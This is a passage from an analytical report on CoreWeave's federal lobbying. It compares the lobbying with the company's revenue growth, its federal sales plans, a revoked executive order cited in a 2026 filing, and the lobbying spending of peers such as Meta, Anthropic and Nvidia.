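CoreWeave did not list sales to the government in its 2025 registration. On October 28, less than five months after Hughes signed the registration, CoreWeave (2025) announced CoreWeave Federal, a business to provide AI computing to federal agencies and defense contractors. The company said it would seek authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security approval program for cloud services. It also presented Intrator's congressional testimony, a larger Washington office and new government affairs staff as preparation for this market, so its policy work and its federal sales plans are hard to separate.

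A month later Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Energy Department to build a national platform for AI-assisted science from government data, federal supercomputers and private computing resources. In December the department named CoreWeave among the organizations that had agreed to collaborate. CoreWeave therefore had a commercial reason to lobby on the order, but the order's mention in the 2026 lobbying report doesn't show whether the lobbyists wanted a contract, more funding for the program or a change in the program's rules.

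Sales calls to career procurement staff generally do not count as lobbying contacts, so the filings would show only part of CoreWeave's effort to win federal business. Oracle, which already sells widely to the government, separately lists procurement, cloud security standards and the certification of cloud providers. Similar entries in CoreWeave's later reports would be clearer evidence that it lobbies for federal sales than the Genesis order alone.

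### The revoked order in the 2026 report

Quiver Quantitative's quotation gives the number and full title of Executive Order 14141. Section 4 of Executive Order 14318 had revoked that order on July 23, 2025, more than five months before the quarter began.

Someone most likely copied the entry from an earlier report. The order was in force for the first half of 2025, when a data center company had good reason to discuss it, and the broad phrase beside it has barely changed since 2023. Some of the text must be newer, because the Genesis Mission order dates from November 2025. But a filer could easily have added that order under one issue code without rereading the text under another.

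The lobbyists may instead have discussed policies that continued after the order ended. Order 14318 also offers federal land for data centers, and the Energy Department kept looking for developers after July 2025. But in that case, the lobbyists would more naturally have cited Order 14318, as Oracle did.

CoreWeave's filer may also have made a mistake. Oracle's report lists an order on AI and young people as number 14772, although the numbering had only reached the 14300s by November 2025. But the number and title match in CoreWeave's text, so its filer would have had to choose the wrong order, not just mistype a digit. It seems even less likely that CoreWeave was lobbying to bring back Order 14141, because Trump had only recently revoked it and CoreWeave has not publicly asked for its return.

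Quiver Quantitative could also have matched the text to the wrong quarter, but the text mentions the Genesis Mission, so it cannot come from a report filed before November 2025. The original filing would confirm the quarter, and the same registrant's earlier reports would help show whether the text was copied. If Order 14141 appears in the same words in early 2025, the text was almost certainly copied. If the order first appears in 2026, one of the other explanations becomes more plausible. Until someone checks, the entry is good evidence of lobbying on federal data center policy, but weak evidence that anyone discussed this order in early 2026.

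## Comparing the lobbying with CoreWeave's growth

The 2026 report that cites the revoked order also gives a quarterly amount of $180,000, the only one that probably covers all of CoreWeave's lobbying. The company's revenue for the same three months was $2.08 billion.

CoreWeave was far smaller when it began lobbying. Its revenue was $15.8 million in 2022 and $229 million in 2023, according to prospectus figures in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $5.13 billion for 2025, up 168% from 2024. Equibles, an index of securities filings, lists revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026, also up 168% from a year earlier.

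| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $229 million | $1.92 billion | $5.13 billion | $8.32 billion to September 30 |
| Cash spent on property and equipment | No figure found | $8.70 billion | $10.31 billion | No figure found |
| Active power at end of period | Under a quarter of 2024's capacity | About 360 MW | Over 850 MW | 1.5 GW at end of June |
| Lobbying | No total found | No total found | No total found | $180,000 in the first quarter |

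The 2023 power entry is based on CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*, which reported that capacity more than quadrupled in 2024. CoreWeave's target for the end of 2026 is 1.85 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026).

EconoTimes also gives a capital spending target of $37–39 billion for 2026, but this isn't comparable with the cash figures in the table. CoreWeave put its capital spending for the fourth quarter of 2025 at $8.2 billion, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, but its cash flow statement shows only $4.06 billion. Equipment that CoreWeave had received but not yet paid for probably explains much of the gap, since its accrued liabilities rose from $0.4 billion to $5.8 billion during 2025. The midpoint of the 2026 target is 155% above 2025, which implies about $14.9 billion for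 2025 on the same measure. Compared with the 2025 cash figure, the increase would appear to be 269%.

### Lobbying as a share of revenue

Only the first quarter of 2026 has both figures needed for the calculation:

$180,000 ÷ $2,080,000,000 = 0.0000865, or about 0.0087%

That is $87 for every $1 million of revenue. If the total were $230,000, as in the earlier example where an outside firm filed the report, the share would be at least 0.011%.

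The share for 2025 cannot be calculated until that year's filings are added up. If CoreWeave had spent the same share of its revenue on lobbying in 2025 as in early 2026, it would have spent about $444,000. A higher total would mean a larger share. The filings for the first quarter of 2025 cover only outside fees, so the 2025 total will be slightly too low for an exact comparison.

Lobbying's share of revenue can fall while the lobbying effort grows, because revenue may grow faster. If the first outside firm charged $50,000 a quarter in late 2023, its fee would have been 0.087% of that year's average quarterly revenue of $57 million. That is ten times the share in early 2026, when lobbying spending was more than three times as high, at $180,000. The same may have happened within 2026. Revenue rose 76% between the first and third quarters, so lobbying spending would have had to reach about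 $317,000 in the third quarter to keep the share level. An increase to $250,000 would have expanded the work considerably, but the share would still have dropped to 0.0068%.

Lobbying's small share of revenue is also a poor measure of influence. A lobbyist's fee doesn't depend on the client's revenue, and a meeting about grid connections costs about the same whether the client has one data center waiting for power or forty. The value of a favorable decision does grow with the company. At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion in committed contracts that it had not yet turned into revenue, and it can collect that money only if it delivers the capacity. A rule that brought several large sites online a few months earlier could be worth far more than the company's entire lobbying budget, which gives CoreWeave a reason to lobby but doesn't show that its lobbying worked.

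### The order of events

CoreWeave signed a master services agreement with Microsoft, its first very large customer, in February 2023. Its first outside lobbying firm registered five to seven months later. This order fits the idea that growth led to lobbying, since the contract gave CoreWeave money and delivery dates to protect.

CoreWeave's lobbying matched its growth less closely in 2024. The company added at least 22 data centers that year, for a total of 32, according to Bisnow, yet the known filings show no new registrant. The outside firm's fees may have risen that year, but CoreWeave did not register its own lobbyist until after it went public.

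The listing itself may have contributed to the lobbying. It raised about $1.5 billion, and CoreWeave was expanding its corporate staff. Sales and marketing costs rose from $18 million in 2024 to $144 million in 2025, and general and administrative costs rose from $119 million to $651 million, although share-based pay accounts for part of both increases. Large public companies normally have a government affairs office, so CoreWeave might have opened one that year regardless of what was happening in Washington.

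CoreWeave made some of its largest commitments after it registered to lobby in April. In the third quarter of 2025, it agreed to a contract with Meta worth up to about $14.2 billion, according to Business Wire. insideHPC's *CoreWeave Reports Record Q3 Results* (2025) lists plans to spend up to $6 billion equipping a data center in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and another £1.5 billion in Britain. The Lancaster site would start at 100 megawatts and could expand to 300. These deals could have led to the registration only if CoreWeave was already preparing them, but they increased what it stood to gain from faster power connections.

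### Growth, new rules or an industry-wide rise

New federal rules explain the timing of CoreWeave's 2025 registration at least as well as growth does. The registration, which named export controls, took effect 17 days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. But the company kept adding policy staff after the Commerce Department dropped the rule, so it was evidently building a lasting operation. The 2025 rule also can't explain why CoreWeave hired a firm in 2023.

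Lobbying on AI was also rising across the economy. For *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House filings for mentions of AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles.

| Year | Lobbyists on all these issues | Their clients | Lobbyists on data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 304 | 68 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 594 | 74 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 821 | 153 |
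| 2025 | 3,570 | 1,024 | 406 |

CoreWeave hired its first lobbying firm in the year that the number of clients lobbying on AI nearly doubled, and registered its own lobbyist in the year that the number of data center lobbyists rose from 153 to 406. Few of the other clients can have grown nearly as fast as CoreWeave, so a company did not need exceptional growth to start lobbying on AI. CoreWeave might well have done so even if it had grown more slowly.

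Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that these counts miss some lobbyists, and CoreWeave's own may be among them. The company's registration describes its lobbying issues without using any of the three main search terms. If its 2025 reports used the same words, Charles Hughes would not be among the 406.

The rise continued in 2026. Cama found that more than 200 organizations, including environmental groups and electric utilities as well as data center companies, lobbied on data centers from April to June, up from fewer than 100 in the same quarter of 2025. Much of their lobbying concerned new federal proposals, such as a bill on who pays for the power that data centers need. The industry-wide rise is therefore partly a response to these proposals, so the two explanations overlap.

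Two estimates of lobbying firms' AI-related revenue both suggest growth but don't form a continuous series. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put it at a record $37.2 million for the fourth quarter of 2025. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That increase implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the record reported for the fourth quarter, so the method or the data probably changed between the two analyses.

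Growth probably made a permanent lobbying operation affordable and worthwhile for CoreWeave, but federal rules influenced when it started and what it worked on, so growth alone does not explain the lobbying. The outside firm's missing 2024 reports would help show which mattered more. Growth would be the better explanation if the firm's fees climbed during 2024 as CoreWeave opened new sites, and the rules would be if fees stayed flat until the export rule and the first data center order appeared in January 2025.

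### What other companies spent

CoreWeave spends little on lobbying compared with the largest AI companies. The table's first-quarter 2026 figures come from Munis (2026), *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. The second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), except Oracle's, which comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

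| Company | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Oracle | No figure found | $2 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |
| Nvidia | No figure found | $1.25 million |
| CoreWeave | $180,000 | No figure found |

In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent about 39 times as much as CoreWeave on federal lobbying, Anthropic nearly nine times as much and OpenAI nearly six times. Oracle spent more than $2 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 and about the same in the second quarter of 2026, so its first-quarter spending was probably around 11 times CoreWeave's.

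These companies lobby on much more than computing infrastructure. Meta's lobbying covers children's online safety, and Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying included cybersecurity and AI safety standards as well as export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The gap in spending on data centers and energy alone could therefore be much narrower than the gap in total spending.

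A young AI company can increase its lobbying quickly. Anthropic's spending in the first quarter of 2026, for example, was more than four times the $360,000 it spent a year earlier. Meta's spending fell by about $900,000 over the same period, even though AI lobbying rose overall.

Another GPU cloud would be a fairer comparison. *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump* (Larreal, Dayak and Lozada) reported that Nebius, one of CoreWeave's closest competitors, hired BGR Group in late 2025 to lobby the White House on data center policy. CoreWeave probably hired Crossroads at about the same time, which is some further evidence of a trend across the sector. The fee BGR reported for Nebius would show whether $180,000 is a lot for a business of this kind. Crusoe and Lambda, two other GPU clouds, would also be useful comparisons, and the official database would show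 any firms or lobbyists registered for them.

### Trade associations and Nvidia

CoreWeave belongs to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose other members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The coalition spent more than $500,000 on federal lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025, nearly three times what CoreWeave spent in the following quarter. The coalition's interests overlap with CoreWeave's. In 2026, for example, it opposed a version of the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on electricity costs, after lawmakers changed the bill to single out data centers from other large power users.

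Crossroads lobbied for both CoreWeave and the coalition, according to a filing that Tanglis and O'Grady cite. The firm may therefore have raised similar issues for both clients, but only the reports that name CoreWeave as the client count toward CoreWeave's total.

The coalition's spending can't be attributed to CoreWeave because many companies fund it and its positions are compromises among them. Adding the coalition's total to CoreWeave's would also count the lobbying share of CoreWeave's dues twice. Some of the coalition's work doesn't appear in lobbying filings. For example, a consulting firm run by a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission represents it in the rule-making discussions of PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC.

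Nvidia has a closer connection to CoreWeave as its supplier, customer and shareholder. It held 1% of the voting power before CoreWeave's listing, NBC San Diego reported. In January 2026 it invested another $2 billion to help CoreWeave build more than five gigawatts of data centers by 2030, according to *Why OpenAI Is Doubling Down on Enterprises* (Palazzolo, 2026). Both companies gain when data centers get power sooner, because Nvidia sells more chips and CoreWeave has more computing to rent out.

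Nvidia's and CoreWeave's interests can conflict on exports, however, as they did over the GAIN AI Act. Attributing Nvidia's $1.25 million in lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2026 to CoreWeave could include money spent opposing a measure that would have helped CoreWeave.

In its 2025 registration, CoreWeave named no outside organization that helped fund and direct its lobbying. CoreWeave registered before Nvidia's latest investment, but it would have to report any such arrangement in a later quarterly filing. Nvidia does not become a backer of CoreWeave's lobbying just by owning its shares or selling it chips.
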